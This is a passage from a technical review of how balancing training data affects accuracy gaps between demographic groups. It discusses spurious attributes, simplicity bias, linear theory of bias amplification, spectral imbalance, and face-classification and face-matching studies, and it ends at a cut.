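| First attribute and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Both attributes and label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The best way to close a gap between two groups was therefore to balance something other than those groups. Differences of a point or so are within the variation between runs. Alloula and colleagues report that using the second attribute did harm in 10 of 16 experiments and had no effect in "the remaining 4", which leaves two experiments unaccounted for. Since the proportions in the data didn't change, any harm came from the training methods. Using random groups generally did harm too.

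Balancing the first attribute against the label leaves some of the link in place. It equalises the four combinations, so the first attribute matches the label exactly half the time over the whole dataset. But in one half of the data the match rate falls from 95% to 73%, which weakens the link, and in the other it falls from 80% to 36%, which reverses it. A model that can see both attributes can exploit this. Alloula and colleagues attribute the remaining link to a correlation between the second attribute and the label, but in the proportions they use, the two are correlated only among examples with the same value of the first attribute.

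Balancing all three variables removes the problem, but the number of groups doubles with each extra two-valued attribute. Checking the attributes one at a time isn't enough. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) assigned digits to two arbitrary groups and coloured three corner pixels so that each pixel was white equally often in both. But 80% of the pictures with one pair of white pixels belonged to the first group, and the trained network predicted that group for 99% of the pictures with that pair. Three pixels give seven combinations to check, and the 52 kinds of object the paper considered in a collection of everyday photographs give about 4.5 quadrillion, although most never occur.

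Balancing many attributes also creates conflicts between goals. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) balanced perceived gender against occupations in data for image-text models. They then added related words such as "computer" and "briefcase" to the balancing, since a model might still link pilots with men through the resemblance between cockpits and machines. The added words reduced the models' general tendency to favour one gender but made balancing less effective at reducing the link between gender and occupation. They think this happened because no set of weights could satisfy all the constraints at once.

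*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) reports a newer training method that uses no attribute labels. On CREMA-D, a collection of acted emotional speech, it improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training whether the same model's results were grouped by sex, by race, by either of two age divisions, or by sex and race together. The paper presents this as robustness to several possible groupings, not as evidence that the method identified each bias.

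### Working without a known graph

A practical objection is that developers rarely know the causal graph. *Causal graphs and fairness in machine learning* describes constructing one as "not trivial and error-prone", though it also found that background knowledge makes graphs learned from data more accurate. Small mistakes in a graph can matter. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) found that common advice, such as dropping sensitive attributes before training, could hold on data from one graph and fail on data from a slightly different one.

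Still, a developer may be able to rule out some cases, because it is usually clear whether the label causes the features, as in object recognition, or the features cause the label. Schrouff and colleagues also show how experiments can narrow down the cause of a failure. They trained VGG on 4,096 CelebA photographs after joint balancing and compared it with several alternatives, testing all of them on balanced data. The last column gives the average difference between the model's outputs for men and women with the same hair colour.

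| Training | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Difference by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, pretrained network | 87.4% | 72.6% | 0.111 |
| Original data with MMD penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

Balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy but left a large gap, so they looked for the condition that had failed. Pretraining hardly changed the difference by gender, which suggests that poor features were not the cause. A mixed feature also seemed unlikely, because the penalty should then have helped the worst group, as it did with the digits. Instead, worst-group accuracy collapsed, which pointed to a second attribute. They found no strong link between blond hair and any of the other 39 attributes in CelebA after balancing, and suggest that several weak links or an unrecorded attribute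 may be responsible.

This diagnosis is tentative because the test set had only 400 photographs, and the accuracies imply that fewer than 90 of them were in the worst group. Worst-group accuracy under the penalty also varied by 17 percentage points between runs. The penalised model treated men and women almost identically but still failed badly on the worst group.

Larger models still needed such checks. Schrouff and colleagues also trained four vision transformers with 17 to 690 million parameters on the balanced photographs, and gender could still be recovered from the features of all four.

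Other checks use the trained model. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares the parts of an image that matter for the task with those that matter for the sensitive attribute. The correlation between the two fell on CelebA and chest X-rays as the training data included more examples that went against the usual link between task and attribute, so this correlation can indicate whether balancing has had an effect.

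The most direct check is to test the model on data with the link reversed. In Müller and Berens's experiment, the model trained without balancing or a penalty scored 79% on both the ordinary X-ray test set and one where sex and diagnosis were unrelated. It scored 46% on the reversed test set, the only one that showed how much the model relied on sex. A developer needs attribute labels to build such a test set, but far fewer than for balancing the training data.

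## Gaps that remain when the groups are equal in number

A gap can remain even when the data are perfectly balanced. When two groups are equal in size and group membership is unrelated to the label, a model cannot use membership as a shortcut for predicting the label. One group's cases may still be harder, its labels noisier or its inputs more varied.

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, give a simple example in which a model has to tell circles from triangles in two groups of equal size. A straight line separates the shapes in one group, but the other group needs a curved boundary. If each group has its own model, the second group's model will make more errors. Bell and Sagun argue that a shared model can widen the gap further, because training tends to find simple rules first and these suit the easier group.

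### Easy and hard pairs of pictures

To get groups of known difficulty for this test, they trained a ResNet18 on the broad categories of CIFAR-100 and measured how well it told each pair apart. It separated flowers from aquatic mammals almost perfectly but had far more trouble telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Other networks ranked the pairs somewhat differently. The distance between two categories' average pictures explained only about 6% of the variation in accuracy, so a developer can't easily tell by inspecting the data which group will be harder.

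Bell and Sagun then combined an easy pair and a hard pair into one task with equal numbers. The network had to give one answer for aquatic and medium-sized mammals, and the other for flowers and carnivores. It reached 100% training accuracy on both pairs, but its test accuracy stayed lower on the hard pair, and the gap was wider than between two networks trained separately, one on each pair. The shared network had twice as many training pictures as either separate one, yet it was less accurate on average, so a shortage of data can't explain the extra gap. They found similar results with pictures of clothes and handwritten letters, though the effect on letters was slight by the end of training.

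Repeating the experiment with 30 combinations of pairs produced an amplification factor, which is the number of points of gap under a shared network for each point of gap between separate networks.

| Network or setting | Amplification factor |
|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.19 |
| LeNet, a small early image network | 0.84 |
| ResNet18, as width increases | falls to almost 1 |
| ResNet18, during training | peaks near 1.2 early, then settles just above 1 |
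| ResNet18, stronger L2 penalty | almost no change |
| ResNet18, penalty on how sharply the output changes with the input | below 1 |

With a factor of 1.19, a gap of 10 percentage points between separate networks becomes about 12 points. The factor's uncertainty is 0.12, apparently a standard error, so this estimate alone is weak evidence of amplification. The evidence that LeNet narrows gaps is stronger, with a factor of 0.84 and an uncertainty of 0.04. But LeNet and the other simple models had poor accuracy overall, and Bell and Sagun suggest that these models may do equally badly on every group. Among the networks they compared, the more accurate ones tended to amplify gaps more.

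Width helps larger models, but the benefit is limited. A factor of 1 means that a wide network has the same gap as separate networks, so the gap remains.

### Photographs of people and homes

FairFace is a collection of face photographs designed to be roughly balanced by race. Crowd workers labeled each photograph with the person's apparent race and age. Bell and Sagun discarded photographs until the race groups were exactly equal in size and had the same mix of ages, then trained a ResNet18 from scratch to classify age. The network did worst on faces labeled Black. The gap between this group and each of the others, with one exception, was wider than it would have been with a separate network for each group.

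For faces annotated as white, every gap was narrower with the shared network than with separate ones, so the exception in the first comparison was presumably the gap between Black- and white-annotated faces. Sharing a network can widen some gaps and narrow others within the same balanced dataset.

Bell and Sagun found a similar pattern on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, after giving each quarter of the income range the same number of pictures. A shared classifier did worse on the poorest homes, and the gaps were wider than when each income group had its own classifier. This test is less well controlled, because the classifier used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which under-represents many regions, and the mix of objects differed between income groups. Bell and Sagun argue that biased pretraining could explain a gap but not why sharing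 a classifier widens it.

Gaps can also persist at equal numbers in text data. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021) tested classifiers that look for signs of depression in people's posts. Even with the same number of people from each group in training, error rates were higher for people of colour than for white users. Adding people from the other groups continued to improve results for the under-represented ones, so at least part of what the classifiers learned carried over from one group to another.

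### A linear model with two groups

Subramonian and colleagues calculate such gaps exactly in a theoretical setting. Each group $s$ has normally distributed inputs with $d$ features, and its answers follow the group's own linear rule plus noise with variance $\sigma_s^2$. The learner multiplies each input by a random matrix to get $m$ numbers, which can be more or fewer than $d$. It then fits a linear regression with one parameter for each number, so the model's size is $m$.

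They define three quantities using $R_s(f)$, the average squared error of model $f$ on group $s$, measured against the group's true rule. The shared model is $f$, and the separate models are $f_1$ and $f_2$.

$$\text{EDD}=|R_2(f_2)-R_1(f_1)|\qquad \text{ODD}=|R_2(f)-R_1(f)|\qquad \text{ADD}=\frac{\text{ODD}}{\text{EDD}}$$

The expected difficulty disparity (EDD) is the gap between groups when each has its own model. The observed difficulty disparity (ODD) is the gap when the groups share one model. The ratio of the two, ADD, measures bias amplification.

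Their main theorem gives each group's error under the shared model when the numbers of examples, features and parameters are all large and in fixed proportions. The error splits into variance and bias, as in Maity and colleagues' theory, and the bias includes the influence of the other group's rule. Both parts are computed by solving a small system of equations that depends on the groups' sizes, spreads, rules and noise levels, the model size, and the strength of the L2 penalty. A second theorem does the same for separate models.

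### Amplification without harm

A difference in spread alone can create a gap between groups. Suppose two groups are equal in size, follow the same rule and have the same noise variance of 1, but the variance of every feature is twice as large in the second group. With almost no penalty and at least as many parameters as features, the formulas give these errors.

| Features per example | Both groups, separate models | Narrower group, shared model | Wider group, shared model |
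|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 4.00 | 0.47 | 0.93 |

With separate models, the two groups have identical errors. Wider inputs make the rule easier to estimate but also magnify any mistake in it, and these effects cancel. A shared model estimates one rule for everyone, so its mistakes add twice as much error for the group with wider inputs. ADD is infinite here because it divides by the error gap under separate models, which is zero, yet both groups have much lower error with the shared model.

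In Bell and Sagun's experiment with the joined pairs, by contrast, amplification came mainly from worse results on the hard group. The same ratio can therefore result from harm to one group or from a benefit that the groups share unequally.

### What model size does in the theory

Subramonian and colleagues mostly studied equal-sized groups with different spreads and different rules, without spurious features. Their formulas closely matched simulations with 25 random seeds. The effect of model size on the gap depended on the ratio of features to training examples.

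| Features per example | Gap under a shared model as the model grows | ADD for very large models |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | falls, then levels off | settles at various values |
| About 1 | rises, then levels off at a high value | far above 1 |
| Above 1 | rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, then falls | above 1 |

A large model therefore amplifies the gap when it has at least about as many features as examples. The middle row follows from the same mechanism as in the simple case. As the number of features approaches the number of examples, the estimated rule becomes very inaccurate, and the error grows more for the group with the wider inputs. At 0.9 features per example, the errors in the simple case would be 6.7 and 13.3.

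The gap levels off because the model is linear. A model with as many parameters as features can already represent every linear rule. When there are fewer features than examples and almost no penalty, adding more parameters changes neither the fit nor the gap.

The ADD ratio can also be misleading near the interpolation thresholds. Each separate model has half the data, so it reaches its threshold at half the size at which the shared model does. With enough features, ADD dips below 1 where the separate models' errors peak and reaches its own peak where the shared model's errors peak. A developer who compared shared and separate models at only one size could therefore find ADD below 1 or at its peak, depending on the size chosen.

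The theory also covers a minority group whose answers depend on features that don't vary in the majority, so the majority's data carry no information about those features. In some settings, the minority's error levelled off above the majority's however large the model became. This gap was smaller when the groups shared more features. These experiments used groups of unequal size, but since the majority's examples can't help, a lack of informative examples matters more here than the ratio of group sizes.

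### Noisier labels in one group

A shared model can also narrow a gap. Suppose two equal-sized groups have the same inputs and the same rule, but the noise variance is 0.05 in one and 0.25 in the other. With 0.2 features per example, separate models have errors of about 0.03 and 0.17. A shared model has an error of about 0.04 on both groups, because it estimates only one rule and the cleaner examples help it do so.

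Subramonian and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, using handwritten digits coloured red or green at random. The task was to classify whether each digit was below 5. They flipped 5% of the training labels for red digits and 25% for green ones. During training, the gap between red and green stayed fairly low when both colours shared a convolutional network but became much larger when each had its own. Raising the label noise on green digits while keeping red at 5% mostly widened the gap between the separate networks.

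Subramonian and colleagues also varied the width of the network's last hidden layer, with 5% noise in both colours. The shared network's gap shrank and levelled off as the layer grew, as the theory predicts when there are fewer features than examples. The separate networks' gap did not shrink to zero, although the two groups differed only in colour. They say that explaining this would require dropping the assumption that red and green digits have roughly the same feature spread.

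The benefit of training one network on two groups depends on the network treating them alike. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes tests on disease classification from images in which 25% of the positive cases in one group were mislabelled. Performance on that group mostly recovered when the network also learned from a correctly labelled group, but it recovered less when the groups were easier to tell apart. A network that can tell the groups apart can learn a separate, wrong rule for the mislabelled one. Maity and colleagues had expected this ability to protect a minority, but it does so only if the minority's labels are reliable.

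In *Bias-inducing geometries*, Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022) model two groups with linear rules. One classifier trained on both groups could do better on both than separate classifiers would, even though the groups had distinct characteristics. They call this benefit positive transfer. They propose training two linked networks, one per group, which can specialise and still learn from each other's data. In their analysis, this method gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than reweighting, but it requires the developer to know the group of each new case.

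When groups differ in both spread and noise, amplification can change direction. For equal-sized groups, Subramonian and colleagues derive an approximate formula for a case in which one group's variation is concentrated in a few features and the other's extends over more of them. If $c$ is the noise variance of the second group divided by that of the first, then without a penalty

$$\text{ADD}\to\frac{c}{|c-1|}$$

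The ratio is 0.11 when $c$ is 0.1, 1 when $c$ is 0.5, infinite when $c$ is 1, and 2 when $c$ is 2. In the derivation, the shared model leaves the second group's error unchanged and reduces the first group's almost to zero. Whether the gap widens or narrows therefore depends on which group initially had the larger error. If the first group had much noisier answers, reducing its error narrows the gap.

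### Limits of the linear theory

The theory covers only regression with normally distributed inputs and a network without non-linear functions. Subramonian and colleagues cite a proof that such models often can't learn even a single neuron with the common ReLU function, so deep networks may amplify bias in ways the theory doesn't cover. The theory also assumes that the groups' features vary along the same directions, though by different amounts. To apply it, a developer would have to estimate each group's spread and label noise, which is hardest for groups with little data.

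Its predictions about training time also conflict with Bell and Sagun's results. In the theory, ADD is close to 1 after short training or with a strong penalty, then rises above 1 in overparameterised models as training continues. In ResNet18, however, amplification was greatest early in training, and the L2 penalty made almost no difference. One reason may be that a linear model that has barely trained predicts values near zero for everyone, so sharing one model between the groups makes no difference, whereas an image classifier can learn to classify an easy group accurately within a few steps. The linear theory is therefore an unreliable guide to when a developer should stop training a deep network.

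Subramonian and colleagues warn against the conventional wisdom that larger models or balanced data reduce bias. Their counterexamples support a modest version of this warning. They prove that neither remedy always works, at least for linear models, but they don't show how often real datasets resemble the bad cases.

### Spread and influence during training

Wider inputs hurt a group in the simple regression case, but they can also help it. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, study a linear classifier that learns from one example at a time. Their two groups have the same average input but somewhat different rules for the label, so the classifier has to compromise. Examples with larger values cause larger updates, and early in training the classifier learns faster about the group with the wider spread. By the end, it has moved towards the rule of the group for which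 this product is larger:

$$\text{share of the data}\times\text{standard deviation of the inputs}$$

Having equal numbers therefore doesn't give groups equal influence. If one group's inputs have twice the standard deviation, the other group must make up two thirds of the data to match its influence. The favoured group can also change during training. For example, a small group with more widely spread inputs can do better at first before a larger group overtakes it. Jain and colleagues reproduced their main findings with deeper networks on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and CelebA.

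In the regression case, both groups followed the same rule, so widely spread inputs could only magnify errors in the model's estimate of that rule. When the groups follow different rules, a group's widely spread inputs also pull the model's compromise towards that group's own rule. Spread alone therefore doesn't determine which group will do worse.

### Spectral imbalance

Developers can directly measure the spread of each class's features in a trained network. In *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced a measure for classes with equal numbers of examples. For each class, they compute a covariance matrix, which records how the features passed to the network's last layer vary together. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the variances along the features' main directions of variation, and together they form the class's spectrum. Spectral imbalance means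 that the spectra differ between classes.

The link to errors is easiest to see with two classes whose features are normally distributed around opposite points, $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. If a linear classifier has weights $\hat\theta$, its error on class $y$ is

$$Q\left(\frac{\hat\theta\cdot\theta^*}{\sqrt{\hat\theta^\top\Sigma_y\hat\theta}}\right)$$

where $\Sigma_y$ is the class's covariance matrix and $Q(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The numerator is the same for both classes. The denominator is the standard deviation of the class's scores, so a class with more variable scores has more errors. If the numerator is 2 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the error rates are 2.3% and 9.1%.

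The classifier's weights also depend on both classes' data. Kaushik and colleagues derived exact errors for this situation in the limit of many examples and features. Simulations with 1,000 training examples, half from each class, agreed well with the theory. When the researchers scaled up all the variances of one class, its error rose sharply and the other class's error rose less.

In another calculation, half of the first class's variances were large, while the proportion of large variances in the second class varied. The gap was smallest when the two proportions matched, but both classes had their lowest error when all of the second class's variances were small. Equalising the spectra from there would have narrowed the gap but raised the error for both classes.

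### How well spectra predict errors

Kaushik and colleagues tested 11 pretrained networks of six types on ImageNet. ImageNet's 1,000 classes each have about 1,300 training pictures, but accuracy varies widely between classes, and the classes with low accuracy differ from one network to another. On average, 31% of the classes differed by more than 100 places in accuracy ranking between two networks.

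| What they compared | Average or overall correlation |
|---|---|
| A class's accuracy and its most predictive eigenvalue | −0.69 |
| A class's accuracy and the overall scale of its eigenvalues | −0.68 |
| A network's gap between its best and worst classes and its spectral imbalance score | 0.90 |

A correlation of −0.69 means that a single eigenvalue accounts for a little under half of the variation in accuracy between classes. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because it uses whichever eigenvalue correlated most strongly in each network. The largest few eigenvalues were poor predictors for most networks. The scale of the eigenvalues gave a similar result, which is more convincing because the scale comes from fitting a single curve to the whole spectrum.

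The score in the last row uses only training images to compare the first- and hundredth-ranked classes on a spectral measure, so a developer could use it to compare networks without testing them. But the correlation of 0.90 comes from only 11 networks, so the true value could plausibly be as low as about 0.65.

None of this proves that spread causes the errors. A class with very varied pictures may be more spread out in the features and also harder to classify for other reasons. Kaushik and colleagues describe spectral imbalance as one of possibly several factors, and leave open how it arises when networks learn their features.

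The researchers found a way to use the spectra without retraining. They made 16 altered versions of ImageNet, with effects such as blur or snow, and compared which versions gave a smaller spread for each class. Using these comparisons to combine a network's predictions on the blurred and snowy versions raised accuracy from about 65% to 67.6% and narrowed the class gap.

### Spectra of groups within a class

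LaBonte and colleagues applied the idea to groups. After finetuning with the best class-balancing method for each of the four standard datasets, they computed the covariance matrix of each group's features. For each class, they divided the largest eigenvalue of the smaller (minority) group by that of the larger (majority) group. The ratio was at least 1 for every class, except in one training run on CelebA, so features generally varied more in the minority groups even after class balancing.

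To see whether the ratio predicts errors, the researchers checked, in three runs per dataset, whether the class with the highest ratio also had the widest accuracy gap between its groups.

| Dataset | Runs in which the two classes matched |
|---|---|
| CelebA | 3 of 3 |
| CivilComments | 3 of 3 |
| Waterbirds | 2 of 3 |
| MultiNLI | 1 of 3 |

Nine matches out of twelve is better than the five to six expected from guessing, given that three of the datasets have two classes and MultiNLI has three. But runs on the same dataset tend to agree, so the evidence amounts to little more than four independent cases. Comparing groups across classes worked less well, because the largest eigenvalue in each dataset belonged to a minority group but not always to the one with the worst accuracy.

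Differences in group size may also inflate the ratio. Estimates of the largest eigenvalue tend to be too high when they come from few examples, as they do for minority groups. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes but not the groups, so their results don't separate the effect of spread from the effect of group size. Repeating the measurement with equal samples from each group would separate them.

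### Giving the harder group more examples

Equal numbers are not necessarily the best mix if groups differ in difficulty. *Representation Matters* (2021) models how each group's error falls as its training examples increase, and shows that the mix with the lowest average error generally depends on the groups' error scales. For example, if a group's error is $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma$ is its error scale and $n$ is its number of examples, a group with twice the $\sigma$ needs four times as many examples to reach the same error. Even with equal scales, the best mix gives small groups more than their share of the population, because extra examples reduce error most in groups that have few.

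Bell and Sagun tried this on FairFace. They restored the photographs of Black-annotated faces that they had discarded, giving that group about 1.6 times as many photographs as each of the other groups, and the gaps shrank substantially. Drawing the group's original photographs twice as often also narrowed the gaps, but by less, probably because repeated photographs add no new information. Developers usually oversample a group because it is small, but Bell and Sagun did so because of the network's errors.

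More examples won't always be enough. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) found that more representative datasets rarely gave fairer classifiers. It attributes this to some groups being much harder to classify than others, and suggests using a more complex model in such cases. This fits Bell and Sagun's finding that wider networks amplify disparities less, though neither result shows that a bigger model would close the gap.

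Disparities are harder to remove when a group's data barely distinguish the classes. *Beyond Global Metrics* (2025) examines a system that detects voice disorders from recordings and does poorly on the youngest and oldest speakers. Most of the young speakers in the data were healthy and most of the old ones had a disorder, so the system might have learned to predict the diagnosis from age. Training it with equal numbers of healthy and disordered voices in every group should have removed that habit, but the results hardly changed. Even after separate calibration for each group, the system tended to give almost every young or old speaker the most common diagnosis for their group, because it couldn't tell healthy and disordered voices apart.

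## Evidence from face recognition and medical images

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of commercial face classifiers, did much to spread the idea that group gaps come from missing data. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that label a face as male or female. Light-skinned people made up 79.6% of one common benchmark and 86.2% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the study grouped types 1 to 3 as lighter and types 4 to 6 as darker.

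| Share misclassified | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker women made up 21.3% of the portraits but at least 61% of each product's errors. The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of faces labelled female that belonged to men. But the groups' errors add up to the overall rate only if each figure is the share of that group misclassified, so the table presents them that way.

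Poor photographs could have caused some of the errors, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were of good quality and covered a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern in this group, where Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes on men or lighter women but misclassified 23.8% of darker women.

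Gender Shades suggested that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or ways of displaying gender that were rarer in the training data. It couldn't test this because none of the companies it audited had disclosed their training data. A general shortage of dark-skinned faces can't explain the Face++ results, since that classifier made almost no mistakes on darker men. Testing these explanations requires models whose training data researchers can control.

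### Balancing the faces in a gender classifier

Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) tested the 2018 diagnosis most closely in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*. They combined photographs from FairFace, the similar UTKFace collection and other sources into a dataset called BalancedFace, aiming for equal shares of 189 combinations of age, race and gender. They then trained the same small network separately on FairFace, UTKFace and BalancedFace. The network's main layers were pretrained on ImageNet and kept fixed, so only the final layers learned from the faces.

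| Women classified correctly | Trained on UTKFace | Trained on FairFace | Trained on BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 55.0% | 65.0% | 72.1% |
| Indian | 76.0% | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| White | 83.0% | 79.2% | 78.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 86.5% | 80.7% | 79.0% |
| East Asian | 88.2% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Gap between best and worst | 33.2 points | 19.5 points | 8.9 points |

Balancing more than halved the gap compared with FairFace, which was already roughly balanced by race. About two thirds of the narrowing came from a 7.1-point gain for Black women, the worse-served group. The rest came from a 3.5-point loss for East Asian women, which is called levelling down because it closes the gap by making results worse for the better-served group.

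Balancing the training data seems to have shifted the decision threshold for Black faces more than it improved the network's ability to tell Black men from Black women. The network trained on UTKFace classified 92.5% of Black men correctly but only 55.0% of Black women, so it apparently tended to classify Black faces as male. With BalancedFace, the figures were 73.5% for men and 72.1% for women. The average over the two sexes changed little: it was about 74% with UTKFace, 70% with FairFace and 73% with BalancedFace. The shift still matters to the women whom the UTKFace network misclassified, but a developer could probably have achieved something similar by adjusting the threshold.

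Bahiru and colleagues split each dataset into its own training, validation and test sets, so the three networks may have been tested on different photographs, which weakens the comparison. They report slightly lower overall accuracy for BalancedFace and describe this as a deliberate trade-off. Part of the drop could come from harder test photographs, because BalancedFace includes children under three, whom its network classified correctly only 68% of the time. They reported no results for that age group on the other two datasets.

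### Unequal mixes in face matching

In face matching, a network decides whether two photographs show the same person. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues tested whether training on equal numbers of people from each racial category gives the fairest results. They trained a network on each of 89 mixes of faces from four categories, which the dataset calls African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Every mix contained 5,000 people with 18 photographs each. The test had 6,000 pairs of photographs for each category, and guessing would get half of them right.

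They measure bias as the variance of the four accuracies, which is the average squared distance from the mean accuracy. A variance of zero would mean the network is equally accurate on all four categories.

| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% of each other category | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 8.2 |
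| 100% African | 78.9% | 71.1% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 8.8 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 0.6 |
| 50% African, 50% Caucasian | 76.4% | 72.9% | 83.7% | 77.1% | 15.2 |

Gwilliam and colleagues emphasise the mix with 30% African faces, which gave the same average accuracy as the balanced mix but a lower variance. This is their weakest evidence, because the variance rose from 8.2 back to 11.9 when they moved 83 of the 5,000 people from the African to the Asian category. Chance differences between training runs therefore probably explain much of the lower variance.

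The more extreme mixes are more informative. The one with the lowest variance, 0.6, levelled down, since it was less accurate than the balanced mix on every category, with accuracy on Caucasian faces falling by 8.6 points. The mix of half African and half Caucasian faces was more accurate than the balanced mix on every category, including those with no faces in training, yet its variance was higher. Someone choosing by variance would therefore pick a network that makes more mistakes on every category. Gwilliam and colleagues don't discuss this problem with their measure, although their results show it.

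Their results also contradict the idea that networks do badly on a group because the training data contain too few of its members. In a separate experiment, they trained networks on 7,000 people from a single category and averaged the results of five runs.

| Trained only on | Accuracy on Asian pairs | Accuracy on Indian pairs |
|---|---|---|
| African faces | 75.0% | 80.9% |
| Asian faces | 71.8% | 66.5% |
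| Caucasian faces | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Indian faces | 68.5% | 75.8% |

A network trained on Caucasian faces was better at matching Asian faces than one trained on Asian faces. A possible reason is that faces fill more of the frame in the Asian and Indian training pictures than in the test pictures, while the African and Caucasian training pictures resemble the test ones. Training data with equal numbers of people from each group may therefore still be more useful for some groups than for others.

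Gwilliam and colleagues doubt that this explanation is complete, because it implies that an even split between African and Caucasian faces should be the fairest mix, and it wasn't. But they judge fairness by variance. If the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible on each category, the even split did beat the balanced mix, so the explanation remains plausible.

Training data can also be balanced by the number of photographs per person, as well as by the number of people. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people per category and ten photographs of each person. They then added 12,500 photographs to one category, either five more of each existing person or ten each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of existing people improved accuracy more in all but one of the comparisons. Adding photographs to one category also improved accuracy for others, and extra photographs of Caucasian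 people improved accuracy for African and Caucasian people almost equally.

Gwilliam and colleagues trained their networks for the 89 mixes on 90,000 photographs each, and the one trained on the balanced mix was right only about 75% of the time. Networks trained on all of the roughly 1.3 million photographs in the same collection are right about 95% of the time, so the best mix at that scale may be different.

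### Imbalance inside a category

Balancing by category assumes that any two members of a category are equally useful for training. Buolamwini and Gebru had already used skin type instead of racial labels because a test collection could include many Black people but few with dark skin.

Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, apply a similar argument to training data. They replace each person's single category label with four scores for how strongly their photographs resemble each category. The scores come from a classifier that they trained on the features of an existing face recognition network. In a dataset with 7,000 people per category, the average scores differed considerably between categories, so a dataset with equal numbers could still be unbalanced when measured by these scores.

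To test whether the scores matter, they removed half of the people in one category and kept everyone in the other three. From the halved category, they kept the 3,500 people with the lowest scores, the 3,500 with the highest, or a random 3,500. The table shows the accuracy on the halved category.

| Category halved | Nobody discarded | Kept lowest scores | Kept random half | Kept highest scores |
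|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 93.4% | 90.0% | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| Indian | 94.9% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 94.7% |
| Asian | 94.2% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Caucasian | 96.7% | 95.7% | 95.6% | 95.8% |

For African faces, the choice of people made a difference of 2.8 points, and the high-scoring half alone was almost as good as all 7,000. The choice made almost no difference for Asian and Caucasian faces. The experiment supports the argument for one category, partly supports it for another, and provides no evidence for the other two.

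Neto and colleagues then balanced the whole dataset by score. One version repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring person from the category with the lowest average score. Another version also counts each person's photographs, which makes people with many photographs less likely to be removed. They compared these sets with random sets of the same size in which the categories are equal in number.

| Training set | People | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Highest error ÷ lowest error |
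|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 28,000 | 96.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 93.4% | 1.99 |
| Random | 24,500 | 96.3% | 94.5% | 93.6% | 93.2% | 1.84 |
| Balanced by score and photographs | 24,500 | 96.2% | 94.7% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 1.58 |
| Random | 14,000 | 93.8% | 92.1% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 1.62 |
| Balanced by score | 14,000 | 92.0% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 91.0% | 1.16 |

The encouraging result came from the set of 24,500 people that takes account of photographs. Average accuracy matched that of the full dataset, and the accuracy gap between Caucasian and African faces narrowed from 3.3 to 2.2 percentage points. African accuracy rose by 0.6 points and Caucasian accuracy fell by 0.5, so almost half of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on Caucasian faces. These changes are small for a test of 6,000 pairs per category, where each accuracy has an uncertainty of about 0.3 points from chance alone.

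The set with the smallest ratio of errors, 1.16, is a clearer case of levelling down. Accuracy was lower than with the full dataset on all four categories, and the error rate on African faces rose from 6.6% to 9.1%. A random set of the same size gave the same average accuracy, but did worse on African and Asian faces and better on Caucasian ones. So balancing by score shifted errors between groups, and using less data raised the average error rate.

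The ratio can also be misleading. When Neto and colleagues kept a random sample of 14,000 people, it improved from 1.99 to 1.62, although results got worse for every category and the gap grew from 3.3 to 3.8 percentage points.

Neto and colleagues point out that a high score only means the classifier easily recognises a person's photographs as belonging to a category in this dataset. Some low scores may come from wrong labels, although the method also worked after they relabelled people according to their scores. Removing low-scoring people tends to remove people whose features fit no single category. The test photographs have only the four category labels, so the results don't show whether the network became worse for such people.

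### Larger face-matching networks

Neto and colleagues also trained deeper networks to check that their method wasn't specific to one size. The results are a rare comparison of model sizes on data about people. All three networks started from random parameters and trained on the full dataset of 28,000 people.

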